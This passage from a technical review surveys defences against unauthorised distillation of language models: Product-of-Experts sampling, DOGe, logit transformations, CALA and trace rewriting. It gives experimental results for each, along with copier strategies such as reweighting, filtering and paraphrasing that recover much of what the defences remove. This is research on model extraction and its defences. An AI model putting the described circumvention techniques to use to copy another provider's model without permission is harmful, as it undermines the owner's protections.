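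The need for checkable answers is a more serious limit. A copier has to recognise wrong answers to know which prompts to repeat, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for right ones. Mathematics and much of programming have checkable answers, but legal advice and essays mostly don't. Anthropic has reported that some copiers used its models to grade answers during reinforcement learning, which is a partial substitute, but such grades are less reliable than an answer key and require still more queries. Deleting repeated text needs no answer key, so this weakness should carry over to other subjects, although both groups tested only mathematics.

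The models were also small. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to apply reinforcement learning after imitation only to models with at most three billion weights, and real copiers probably train models many times larger. It is hard to say whether larger models would favour the copier or the defender. A more capable student finds more solutions by itself, so both the teacher and the defence matter less. But copiers turn to a stronger teacher mainly for problems their own models can't solve, and on those problems the student has few successes of its own to learn from if the traces are bad. The Llama student, which had the most to gain from its teacher, was also the one that did not recover with reinforcement learning.

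## Product-of-Experts sampling and students that reweight their data

A copier who suspects that some answers are bad can train on all of them and give more weight to the ones that help most, instead of cleaning or discarding the bad ones. In *The Distillation Game*, Youssef Allouah, Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues model this copier and the teacher's owner as players in a game. They use the game to derive a way to reweight the data, as well as Product-of-Experts sampling, an alternative to antidistillation sampling that needs less compute.

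### A game with two budgets

Let x be a prompt and y a possible answer to it, including any reasoning. The training value v(x, y) is a number that is higher the more a student would gain from training on that answer. The teacher normally gives answers with probabilities π_ref. The owner changes these to π_rel, the probabilities customers actually face. The copier then chooses how heavily to weight each answer, so that the student effectively trains on a third distribution, π_eff. The game is

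V(ε, ρ) = min over π_rel of [ max over π_eff of E v(x, y) ]

with KL(π_rel ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε and KL(π_eff ‖ π_rel) ≤ ρ

E is the average over prompts and over answers drawn from π_eff, and both divergences are also averaged over prompts. The owner looks for the altered outputs that minimize the value a student can get from its best reweighting.

The budget ε limits how far the owner may move from the teacher's normal outputs. The divergence is large when the owner releases answers the teacher would almost never give, so it penalises nonsense. The budget ρ limits how selective the copier can be, and at ρ = 0 the student is passive. However large ρ is, the copier can only choose among answers the owner released, so this setup leaves out copiers who rewrite the answers or continue with reinforcement learning.

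### The two best responses

For a fixed v, each player's best response to the other has a simple form:

π_eff ∝ π_rel · exp(η v)  for the student

π_rel ∝ π_ref · exp(−λ v)  for the teacher

The student scales valuable answers up and the teacher scales them down. The budgets determine η and λ, and a larger budget allows a larger value. To show that the student's formula is the best one, Allouah and colleagues rearrange the definition of the divergence. For any distribution π that the copier might choose,

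E_π[v] − KL(π ‖ π_rel)/η = constant − KL(π ‖ π_eff)/η

The left side is the value the copier obtains minus a penalty for being selective. Since a divergence is never negative, the right side is largest when π equals π_eff. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the teacher's formula.

Reweighting can undo the defence. If the owner and the student use the same v and η equals λ, the exponentials in the two formulas cancel and the student trains on the teacher's normal distribution. Suppose the teacher would normally give a useful answer (v = 1) and a useless one (v = 0) equally often. At λ = 1, the owner releases the useful answer only 27% of the time. A student with η = 1 gives it 2.7 times the weight of the useless one, so the two again count equally in training. The student still gets fewer distinct useful answers than it would without the defence, and in practice it has to estimate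 v without knowing the owner's settings.

The teacher's formula minimises the average value of the answers before any reweighting, so it is the best response to a student that doesn't reweight. Allouah and colleagues also analyse the full game, where the owner anticipates the student's reweighting and minimises the average of ln Σ π_rel exp(ηv). A few very valuable answers can dominate that sum, so the owner would concentrate on suppressing those. The defences in their experiments use the simpler formula.

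### From antidistillation sampling to a mixture of two models

The game doesn't define the training value v. One choice is how much a small training step on the answer lowers a proxy student's loss ℓ on a protected task, −⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(y | x)⟩. The teacher's best response is then π_ref · exp(λ⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p⟩), which is the rule behind antidistillation sampling applied to a whole answer at once. With this choice, v is the penalty of Savani and colleagues with its sign reversed.

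Allouah and colleagues propose a value that needs no gradients:

v(x, y) = ln π_ref(y | x) − ln p(y | x)

Here p is the proxy's probability for the answer. The value is high when the teacher finds an answer likely and the proxy does not, which suggests that the answer contains something the proxy has yet to learn. With γ as the perturbation strength, the teacher's best response becomes

π_rel ∝ π_ref · exp(−γ(ln π_ref − ln p)) = π_ref^(1−γ) · p^γ

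Product-of-Experts sampling uses a weighted geometric mixture of the two models. The name comes from Hinton's 2002 work on combining models by multiplying their probabilities. Computing the mixture over all possible answers is infeasible, so the method applies it one token at a time. It runs both models on the text so far, averages their log-probabilities with weights 1 − γ and γ, divides by the temperature and draws a token.

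Suppose the teacher can begin a solution in two ways, with γ = 0.65 and a temperature of 1. The teacher's and proxy's probabilities are invented.

| Token | Teacher | Proxy | Teacher^0.35 × proxy^0.65 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okay | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.423 | 0.48 |
| To | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.452 | 0.52 |

An ordinary weighted average would give almost the same result here as the geometric mixture, but the two differ when one model gives a token almost no probability. If the teacher gave some other token a probability of one in a million and the proxy gave it one in ten, an ordinary average would raise it to 6.5%, while the geometric mixture would raise it only to about 0.2%. Antidistillation sampling has no mechanism for keeping such tokens unlikely.

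The simpler value also doesn't require worked answers from a protected task, so the owner doesn't have to decide in advance which skill to protect. But it is a crude measure, because the gap between the models includes the teacher's tone, habits and mistakes as well as its skills, and the mixture suppresses all of them.

Contrastive decoding, an earlier method for improving generated text, subtracts a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong model's to widen the gap between them. Product-of-Experts sampling adds the two models' log-probabilities, which makes the teacher write more like the weaker model, the proxy. At γ = 1, customers would get the proxy's answers. A student trained on those answers would be a useful comparison, but the highest γ tested was 0.75 on GSM8K and 0.90 on MATH.

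### How much the students learned

The experiments used the same DeepSeek teacher, Qwen proxy and Llama student as the original tests of antidistillation sampling. The student trained on 5,238 GSM8K answers or 5,000 MATH answers. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over three runs. Allouah and colleagues chose the settings to keep the two defended teachers about equally accurate.

| Benchmark and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Reweighting student | Generation time |
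|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the reweighting student's by only 5. Product-of-Experts sampling lowered them by 18 and 7 points. With the reweighting student, the teacher lost nearly a point of accuracy for each point the student lost. Libon and colleagues found about the same ratio for antidistillation sampling after a language model had cleaned the traces.

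The table doesn't establish which defence is stronger. The two reweighting students on GSM8K are 2.0 points apart, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.2 points. The order of the passive students also reversed in another experiment with new traces and slightly higher perturbation strengths, where Product-of-Experts sampling held the passive student to about 31% and antidistillation sampling held it to about 33%.

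The MATH results are noisier still. Allouah and colleagues report that reweighting raised the accuracy of students facing antidistillation sampling by about 50% on both benchmarks, but on MATH this amounts to 4.5 points. With Product-of-Experts sampling the gain was 3.9 points, and the passive student's standard error alone was 2.9, so that gain could easily be due to chance. The teacher was also limited to 1,024 tokens before giving an answer, which probably cut many of the longer solutions short. Product-of-Experts traces are often much shorter, which may be why the defence appeared to reduce the teacher's accuracy on MATH so little.

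Normal traces also gave students less of an advantage on MATH, so there was less to protect. In a separate experiment, the same Llama model scored 11.3% after training on only questions and final answers, about four points below a student trained on normal traces. The passive students of both defended teachers scored below 11.3%, so they would have done better without the traces. The reweighting students scored about two points above 11.3%.

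On GSM8K, the student scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. Both defences therefore left even passive students with a large gain, although some of it probably came just from practice in writing solutions in the expected form. The student reached 52% to 55% when trained on reasoning text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A copier who reweights the data would therefore get nearly as much from either defended teacher as from those commercial models.

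### What a reweighting student needs

The copier sets aside some problems with known solutions. At each training step, the software compares the gradient of the student's loss on these problems with the gradient for each trace in the current batch. A trace has a high value v if training on it would lower that loss. The software weights the traces in proportion to exp(ηv), with η = 0.5 in these experiments, so a trace whose value is 4 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight.

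The copier does not need to know which defence the owner uses or have access to the teacher or proxy. But the method takes extra computation for every trace, and it needs labelled problems of the kind the copier wants the student to solve. The researchers set aside 2,246 problems for GSM8K and 2,500 for MATH. A copier who wants a general assistant would have to assemble such a set for many subjects, including some where correct answers are hard to define.

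These extra problems could have given the reweighting student an unfair advantage, because the passive student never used them. But when the teacher was undefended, reweighting its traces barely changed the student's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 56.7% with reweighting and 57.2% without. The gains under the two defences therefore seem to come from avoiding bad traces rather than from the additional labelled data.

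Some of the bad traces are easy to spot. In one pair of examples, the high-weight trace correctly calculates that a driver who covers 37,000 miles every four months drives 999,000 miles in nine years. The low-weight trace begins a problem about a spaceship, then repeats the word "raiding" hundreds of times. Allouah and colleagues tested whether filtering by simple rules would work as well as reweighting. They removed every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, then trained a passive student on the rest.

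| Defence, GSM8K | Passive, all traces | Passive, filtered traces | Reweighting, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 32.7 | 35.3 | 51.0 |
| Product-of-Experts | 31.1 | 36.5 | 49.2 |

Filtering recovered only a small part of what reweighting recovered. It is less precise than Libon and colleagues' method because it discards the whole trace, whereas they deleted only the repeated passages. The filter also helped more against Product-of-Experts sampling, so this defence must produce some obviously broken text too.

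Allouah and colleagues deliberately limited their student to reweighting and suggest richer attacks as a next step. A copier who combined reweighting with cleaning, repeated prompts or reinforcement learning might recover more than they measured. The estimate of v is also rough because the software compares only the few traces in each batch, so a good trace in a good batch may get less weight than a mediocre trace in a bad one.

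### Whether people can follow the traces

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* argues that tests of a defence should cover the fluency and usability of the reasoning as well as the teacher's accuracy. Allouah and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score traces on whether a reader could check them:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No steps that a reader could check, mostly repetition, garbled text or irrelevant material |
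| 2 | A few such steps among a lot of other material |
| 3 | The main steps are recognisable, but some lack justification or the reader has to skip irrelevant text |
| 4 | Nearly every step is relevant and checkable |
| 5 | Every step is relevant and checkable |

The judge saw the problem, the final answer and the trace, in random order and without the name of the defence. Its instructions were to treat long and short traces alike. On both benchmarks, Product-of-Experts sampling produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling and came closer to the undefended teacher.

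To check the judge, a human rater scored 30 traces, ten from each kind of teacher, without knowing which teacher produced each one. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's scores differed from the human's by 0.40 points on average and were 0.13 points higher overall. This is reasonable support for a large difference between the defences, but weaker evidence for fine distinctions, because 30 traces are few and any two careful readers would give a page of "raiding" a 1.

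The published examples illustrate what the scores reflect. One problem asks how many seats stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight if passengers may use only three quarters of each row. The normal teacher finds the answer, 24, and then checks it several times. The Product-of-Experts trace reaches it in four numbered steps. The antidistillation trace repeats the question twice with "raid" scattered through it and never starts solving it. In most of the other examples, the antidistillation trace is long but coherent.

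Product-of-Experts sampling can change the method as well as the wording. In another problem, f(xy) = f(x)/y and f(30) = 20, and the task is to find f(40). The normal teacher and the antidistillation trace both derive the general formula, f(x) = 600/x. The Product-of-Experts trace substitutes x = 30 and y = 4/3 directly into the rule and gets 15. A customer may well prefer the shorter solution, but a student trained on it isn't shown how to derive the general formula.

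### Running time and the choice of proxy

Antidistillation sampling needs two passes through the proxy for every token, and Product-of-Experts sampling needs one. If running time depended only on the number of weights, these passes would add about 86% and 43% to the running time of a seven-billion-weight teacher. On GSM8K, the measured increases were 193% and 64%, so some of the difference may come from the implementations. For a teacher many times larger than its proxy, either defence should add a smaller percentage.

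A smaller proxy would also save time, but it changes how the defences behave. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the three-billion-weight proxy with one half its size and left λ unchanged, antidistillation sampling reduced the teacher's GSM8K accuracy to 21%. They had to lower λ by about half to bring the teacher back to 82%, and the reweighting student then reached 51.7%. Product-of-Experts sampling was easier to transfer because γ is a share between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the size of the proxy's gradients. With γ unchanged, the teacher still scored 78.0%, but the reweighting student reached 52.9%. The defence had therefore lowered the teacher's accuracy by nine points and the student's by only about four.

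## Retraining the teacher's output layer

Antidistillation sampling and Product-of-Experts sampling both run a proxy student for every token a customer receives. An owner can avoid this by using the proxy only during training and building the perturbation into the model, as Ma and colleagues did with nasty teachers for image classifiers. Three defences do the same for language models. At each position, the body of the network produces a list of numbers h, its internal state, and a final layer with weights W turns h into logits, z = Wh. All three defences leave the body as it is and change only how h becomes z.

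### DOGe

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrained W itself. The name stands for "defensive output generation". For each token of the training text, the loss is

L = −ln p(y) − λ · m · (1/N) Σᵢ KL(p ‖ qᵢ)

Here y is the correct token, p is the teacher's distribution and qᵢ is that of proxy student i, with both softened at temperature 2 in the second term. The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second lowers the loss when the teacher gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the proxies. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would pull the teacher towards the proxies, but its text describes maximising the divergence.) The mask m is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so the second term applies only to the reasoning. But the same W also produces the answer, so the second term can still change it, and only the first term counteracts this.

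DOGe increases the teacher's divergence from the proxy, KL(p ‖ q), whereas Product-of-Experts sampling, the defence in *The Distillation Game*, reduces it. Both can work because the divergence measures only how unfamiliar the text is to the proxy. Some of a normal teacher's unfamiliar text reflects skill that the student lacks, whereas DOGe adds unfamiliar text that teaches nothing. Li and colleagues give a theorem that students will do worse, but it assumes that whatever diverges from the proxies is also hard for other students to learn from, which is supported by experiments rather than proof.

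The main experiments retrained the teacher's output layer, W, for 100 steps on the teacher's own answers to GSM8K questions, using one proxy, and then trained students from different model families, each with about one billion weights. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for a DeepSeek teacher with seven billion weights.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
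|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

With a Qwen3-8B teacher, the Llama student lost 8 to 18 points and the Gemma student 15 to 23. The losses extended to science and common sense, even though the defence had trained only on mathematics.

The baseline for these losses is unclear. Li and colleagues say in one place that the comparison student was trained by the undefended teacher and in another that it was not distilled at all. Some students may still have gained from the defended teacher if the first description is right, but all of them did worse than with no distillation if the second is. Li and colleagues also describe the Gemma student's score on CommonsenseQA as about five times worse, which implies a fall from roughly 49% to 10%. Each question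 has five options, so guessing would score 20%, and a student at 10% must often have failed to give a recognisable answer. Some of the damage may therefore be to the form of its answers rather than to its knowledge.

### Whether the DOGe teacher stays as good

Li and colleagues claim that the defence preserves or even improves the teacher's performance. Their results support the weaker claim that it roughly preserves performance. The defended teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K, which is about 20 of the 1,319 test questions, but this result comes from a single random seed and could be chance. The defended teacher had also trained further on GSM8K questions, unlike the teacher they compare it with. It lost 2.4 points on science, which that training did not cover.

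The result also depends on keeping λ within a narrow range. At a third of the default value, the defence gave only modest protection, and at about three times the default, both teacher and student scored nearly zero. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* reports a rerun of DOGe with its official code. The usable versions scored 83% to 87% on GSM8K, in most cases several points below the undefended teacher, and some runs fell to about 31%.

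Li and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge small samples of traces, and it rated 19% to 31% of them unnatural, depending on the benchmark. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives no rate for the original teacher. This is especially a problem because the judge was told to count redundant checking as unnatural, and reasoning models often check their work repeatedly. A typical DOGe trace adds expressions of doubt and unnecessary checks. In one trace, which they call a rare failure, the reasoning mixes languages and contains stray words, although the answer is correct.

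Hartman and colleagues quote a DOGe trace containing the phrase "savings account vertical straight line" and argue, without testing it, that an imitator could filter out or resample such text. They also declined to compare DOGe with their own defence because they expect retraining on a narrow set of tasks to make the model forget other skills. DOGe's small losses on two multiple-choice tests, one of science and one of common sense, are evidence against severe forgetting, but these tests cover little of what a general assistant does.

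### Altering what the probabilities reveal

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a copier who has reference answers and sees the teacher's full logits as well as its text. Few commercial services now expose full logits. The student must use the same set of tokens as the teacher so that it can match the logits one by one. At each position in an answer, half of the student's loss comes from the correct next token and half from the teacher's soft label.

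Their aim is to reduce the conditional mutual information between the text so far, X, and the logits, Z, given the correct next token, Y:

I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Y, Z)

H measures uncertainty. The conditional mutual information measures how much the logits help someone who already knows the next token guess the earlier text. Suppose the next token is "Paris". If the runners-up are "Versailles" and "Vienna", the text was probably about history, and if they are "Milan" and "London", it may have been about fashion. A student learns from such differences. If the conditional mutual information were zero, the logits would give no information about the text beyond what the next token gives. Ye and colleagues had used the same idea for image classifiers.

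The defence multiplies the logits by a matrix M = E + AB, where E is the identity matrix and A and B are narrow matrices of rank 32. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would have 22.5 billion entries, while A and B together have about 10 million. Since M(Wh) = (MW)h, where W is the final layer's weight matrix and h is its input, an owner could merge M into W and avoid any extra computation.

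Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by M cannot increase the conditional mutual information. The same is true of any fixed processing of the logits, and the proof does not show that the information decreases. A matrix of this form normally has an inverse, in which case the multiplication loses no information and a copier who knew M could recover the original logits exactly.

The protection must therefore come from how A and B are trained. One part of the loss keeps the correct token likely, and the other penalises similarity between the gradients that the altered and original logits produce in a proxy student. MAD, the classifier defence of Orekondy and colleagues, has the same aim, but it computes a new alteration for each query, whereas here the owner learns one transformation in advance. By the end of training, the two gradients were about 101 degrees apart.

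Fang and colleagues tried four distillation methods. The table gives the best student's accuracy in percent for each case, since a copier would keep that student.

| Test and student | Reference answers only | With original logits | With altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 63.8 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.9 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
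| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.4 |

On GSM8K, the larger Qwen student gained three points from the altered logits. In the other rows, the altered logits hurt the student, but a copier could ignore them and train on the reference answers alone. If the copier chose the better option in each row, the defence would lower the student's score by only about one to five points. The teacher's own accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 53.8% to 50.4%.

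The defence also worked better on the proxy models it was trained against. On GSM8K, it lowered the proxies' accuracy by an average of 8.8 points and other students' accuracy by 4.5.

### Right answers with degraded reasoning

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* starts from a fault in earlier defences that it calls "anti-distillation hacking", in which the final answer stays right but the reasoning becomes useless to a reader. The antidistillation trace about a painter's sales shows this fault. In one of the paper's examples, a model using antidistillation sampling correctly solves a problem about jello cups in three sentences, then repeats Chinese characters about 900 times before giving the correct total, $15.

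Their defence, CALA, keeps W and adds a small trained network A, the adapter, so that z = Wh + δA(h). The perturbation strength δ runs from 0, which gives the original teacher, to 1. Each training step has two aims:

- To make the traces poor training data, the software temporarily moves a proxy's weights a small step in the direction that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's traces. The adapter then learns to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of this worse copy, considering only the copy's 50 most likely tokens.
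- To keep the text useful, the adapter learns to stay close to the original teacher's probabilities, again over likely tokens. It also stays close to a prediction taken from a middle layer, which the researchers expect to favour smooth continuations.

These aims sometimes agree and sometimes conflict, so a fixed weighting would be fragile. Let gₐ be the gradient for the first aim and gᵤ the gradient for the second. CALA updates the adapter with gᵤ + μgₐ, where

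μ = max(0, ½ − ⟨gᵤ, gₐ⟩ / ‖gₐ‖²)

The fraction measures how much of gₐ is already present in gᵤ. If gₐ = (1, 0) and gᵤ = (0.8, 0.6), the fraction is 0.8, so μ is 0 and training follows gᵤ alone. If gᵤ is instead (−0.5, 1), following it alone would undo some of the protection. The fraction is −0.5, so μ is 1 and the update becomes (0.5, 1). The rule makes the smallest change to gᵤ that leaves at least half of gₐ in the update.

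The table shows GSM8K results, averaged over three runs, with the usual DeepSeek teacher and a Llama-3.2-3B student. Accuracies are in percent. GPT-4o mini scored fluency from 1 to 100, regardless of whether the mathematics was right. The student's accuracy before distillation was 43.5%.

| Defence | Teacher | Student | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97.3 |
| CALA, δ = 0.25 | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
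| CALA, δ = 0.80 | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
| CALA, δ = 0.85 | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |
| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 |

CALA does not lower the teacher's score at δ = 0.25, and it barely affects the student. At δ = 0.80, both scores drop by nearly ten points, but the student still scores above its pre-distillation baseline. It falls below that baseline only after the teacher has lost 21 points. On MMLU, the student rose from 25.6% to at least 47% at every strength tested.

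CALA's clearest advantage is fluency, but the comparison favours CALA because it used a lower sampling temperature, which makes almost any model's text cleaner. In these three rows, CALA sampled at temperature 0.5 from only the 50 most likely tokens, while antidistillation sampling used a temperature of 0.9 or 1.0.

Fluent reasoning can still be wrong, so the researchers also checked whether the traces from both defences were valid. They used the same 50 problems for each, with the teachers at about 79% accuracy, and the markers didn't know which method had produced each trace. CALA had 36 fully valid traces and antidistillation sampling had 31, a difference that could easily be chance. Six of CALA's 42 correct answers followed invalid reasoning. CALA had therefore reduced visible nonsense more clearly than it had reduced invalid reasoning. At δ = 0.85, one trace consisted of about a thousand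 blank lines followed by a wrong answer.

The evidence for the conflict rule is weak. Without the rule, a student trained on a teacher with 67% accuracy reached 42.0% accuracy, compared with 34.2% for the full method at a similar teacher accuracy. But the 34.2% figure came from a single run. Over three runs, the full method averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5, so much of the apparent benefit may be noise.

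### Speed and control

Retraining saves a lot of computation when the model answers queries. On one H100 processor, antidistillation sampling raised the average time per token by 78% and CALA raised it by 17%. A batch of answers took 26 seconds with the undefended teacher, 32 with CALA, and 89 with antidistillation sampling, which was slower per token and also generated nearly twice as many tokens. Antidistillation sampling nearly doubled peak memory, while CALA barely changed it. DOGe should add no running time, because the new W is the same size as the old one.

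The three methods offer less control than antidistillation sampling, which lets a service choose a new λ for every request, though how much less varies. With DOGe, a different strength requires another training run, although Li and colleagues point out that a provider can store several versions of the final layer and switch between them. CALA's δ can change with every request, but fine control is difficult, since raising δ from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the teacher's score by almost 12 points. An owner could presumably also use δ to scale the matrix of Fang and colleagues, as E + δAB, but they did not test this.

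Li and colleagues also argue that a built-in defence protects a model whose weights the owner has released. But DOGe changes only the final layer and trains it for just 100 steps, so someone with the weights could try to retrain that layer on ordinary text.

### Students that filter

Neither Li and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested an adaptive student, as *The Distillation Game* points out. Fang and colleagues varied the distillation method and the weight on the logits, but their students never tried to detect or undo the alteration. *Antidistillation is Cheap* makes the same criticism of most work in the field.

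The CALA researchers tested one adaptive student. Before training, the copier used the student's base model to compute the perplexity of each trace, which is high when the model predicts the text poorly, and discarded the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity. The table gives the student's GSM8K accuracy in percent, without and with this filtering, from single runs.

| Teacher's accuracy | CALA | Antidistillation sampling |
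|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 55.5 → 56.4 | 61.0 → 59.6 |
| About 84 | 50.8 → 54.0 | 55.7 → 56.7 |
| About 79 | 47.3 → 51.8 | 50.4 → 50.0 |
| About 65 | 34.2 → 44.6 | 38.6 → 41.3 |

Filtering helped the student more against CALA than against antidistillation sampling, and at the strongest setting it brought the student back above its undistilled baseline. After filtering, antidistillation sampling gave better protection than CALA at the two stronger settings. But perplexity is a poor filter for antidistillation sampling. Hartman and colleagues found that its traces on GSM8K had lower perplexity than normal ones, probably because long repetitions are easy to predict, so this filter would tend to keep them. Deleting the repetitions, which worked for Libon and colleagues, is a better attack on that defence. The CALA researchers did not try paraphrasing the traces or keeping only those a checker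 had approved.

A more capable student can also resist CALA without any filtering. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.7% on GSM8K after training on traces from a CALA teacher that scored 65.1%. Antidistillation sampling held the same student to 54.3% with the teacher at about the same accuracy.

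## Rewriting reasoning traces before release

The defences for text described so far change the teacher's tokens as it writes them, which can also spoil its answer. An owner can avoid this by letting the teacher finish normally and then editing the trace. The customer reads the edited trace, and any student trains on it. The final answer can stay the same, which is why most of these defences have almost no reported loss of teacher accuracy.

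The table shows four such methods applied to an example problem from *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Twelve dogs are on a stage, half standing on their back legs and half on all fours, and the question is how many paws touch the ground. The wording of the traces is invented.

| Version | Trace |
|---|---|
| Original | There are 12 dogs, so each group has 6. The first group has 2 paws down each, and 6 × 2 = 12. Wait, did I count every dog? Yes, 6 + 6 = 12. The second group has 4 each, and 6 × 4 = 24. Then 12 + 24 = 36. |
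| Results moved forward (PART) | Each group has 6 dogs, half of 12. The first has 12 paws down, since 6 × 2 = 12. The second has 24, since 6 × 4 = 24. The total is 36, since 12 + 24 = 36. |
| Instructed rewriting | The canine set admits an equipartition by posture. Weighting each class by its contact multiplicity and aggregating yields 36. |
| Skeleton editing | Ground contact reflects two postures in equal proportion. The quadrupedal half accounts for most of it. Final answer: 36. |
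| Sentence deletion | The original without "Wait, did I count every dog?" and the check after it |

### Putting results before their working

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui et al., 2025) presents PART, the method that changes the least content. A small model trained for the purpose removes self-talk such as "wait" and moves each intermediate result ahead of the working that supports it. A person can check "24, since 6 × 4 = 24" as easily as the same step in the usual order, but a student model trained on it learns to write 24 before it has multiplied anything. On a new problem, it would tend to guess a result and then justify it.

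The measured harm is moderate. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a student with 32 billion weights scored 54.2% after training on original traces and 46.9% after training on PART traces, a difference of about two problems. Ding and colleagues found that even students trained on many PART traces did worse than students trained on fewer original ones. They also found, using comparisons of wording and meaning as well as human judgements, that PART kept far more of the original information than summaries did.

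The copier receives that information too and, as Javaheri and colleagues argue, can usually turn informative text back into training data. Here the copier could ask a language model to put each result back after the steps that lead to it.

### Rewriting on instruction

Telling a capable language model to spoil the trace does far more damage. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026; not the group behind nasty teachers) used the same seven-billion-weight DeepSeek teacher as most earlier work. They passed its traces to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. In their first instruction, they asked for a version that would be unhelpful for distillation but keep the correct answer.

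To find a better instruction, the researchers had another language model propose candidates. They scored each candidate by using it to rewrite 100 GSM8K traces, training three proxy students on the rewritten traces, and measuring how much the students' accuracy fell. After five rounds, the best-scoring instruction was to use "esoteric, formal, and densely technical" language that would obscure the reasoning for non-specialists.

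They compared this with a gradient-guided method. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Starting from the embeddings E of a finished trace, the software repeats the update

E ← Π(E + α · sign(∇L))

L estimates the proxy student's loss on test questions after one training step on the trace, so each update makes the trace worse training data. α is the step size, and Π keeps every number within 0.25 of its original value. After ten updates, the software replaces each embedding with the nearest real token, leaving the final answer unchanged. This changed over 100 tokens in an average GSM8K trace but harmed students much less than the instructed rewriting did. Ma and colleagues do not settle why, but swapping scattered tokens may leave too many steps intact.

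The table gives students' accuracy in percent with the best instruction.

| Benchmark and student | Normal traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The rewritten traces were therefore only slightly better training data than bare answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, students' accuracy fell to about 10%, roughly the level expected from guessing. But someone copying the model would notice such a large drop and discard the data.

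The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K, 22 on MATH and 34.7 on MMLU-Pro, because the much larger rewriter corrected its mistakes. An owner with such a rewriter would presumably sell the rewriter's answers directly, so the tests in which a model rewrites its own traces are more realistic. When the seven-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own GSM8K traces, its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1% and the Llama student's fell from 57.7% to 30.2%. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, its accuracy stayed at about 93% and the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. These effects are smaller than in the main results, but still larger than most defences achieve with so little loss of teacher accuracy.

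Ma and colleagues also told the teacher to solve problems in the same obscure style from the start, without a separate rewriting step. Students trained on this text came within three points of those trained on normal traces. The teacher may have largely ignored the instruction, or obscure vocabulary may do little harm while the steps remain. (*Antidistillation is Cheap* reports more success with style changes made during generation.)

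Ma and colleagues measured readability by having Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite score 150 MATH traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and ease of reading. The original traces averaged 4.01, the rewritten ones 3.83 and those from antidistillation sampling 2.71. Rewriting raised perplexity from 2.33 to 3.79, as one would expect from unusual vocabulary. The judge's scores are hard to reconcile with an instruction to confuse non-specialists, but a language model is hardly a non-specialist reader, and they report no test with human readers.

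The adaptive students were weak. One copier paraphrased the traces with Parrot, a small program from 2021, which broke up the traces' format and lowered the student's accuracy further. Another gave more weight to the most informative steps, which also lowered accuracy. Neither used a current language model to turn the dense prose back into plain steps, which is the obvious response to this defence.

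### Editing the skeleton

Li and colleagues, who are not the group behind DOGe, remove steps by design. Their method works in three stages:

1. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reduces the trace to a list of short claims and records which earlier claims each one depends on.
2. A program merges the claims into blocks of up to four. It first merges claims that depend on the same earlier ones, then claims that follow each other in a chain.
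3. The teacher turns the blocks into formal prose. Its prompt forbids full derivations, discourages numbers and rules out words such as "first" and "because". The original final answer goes at the end.

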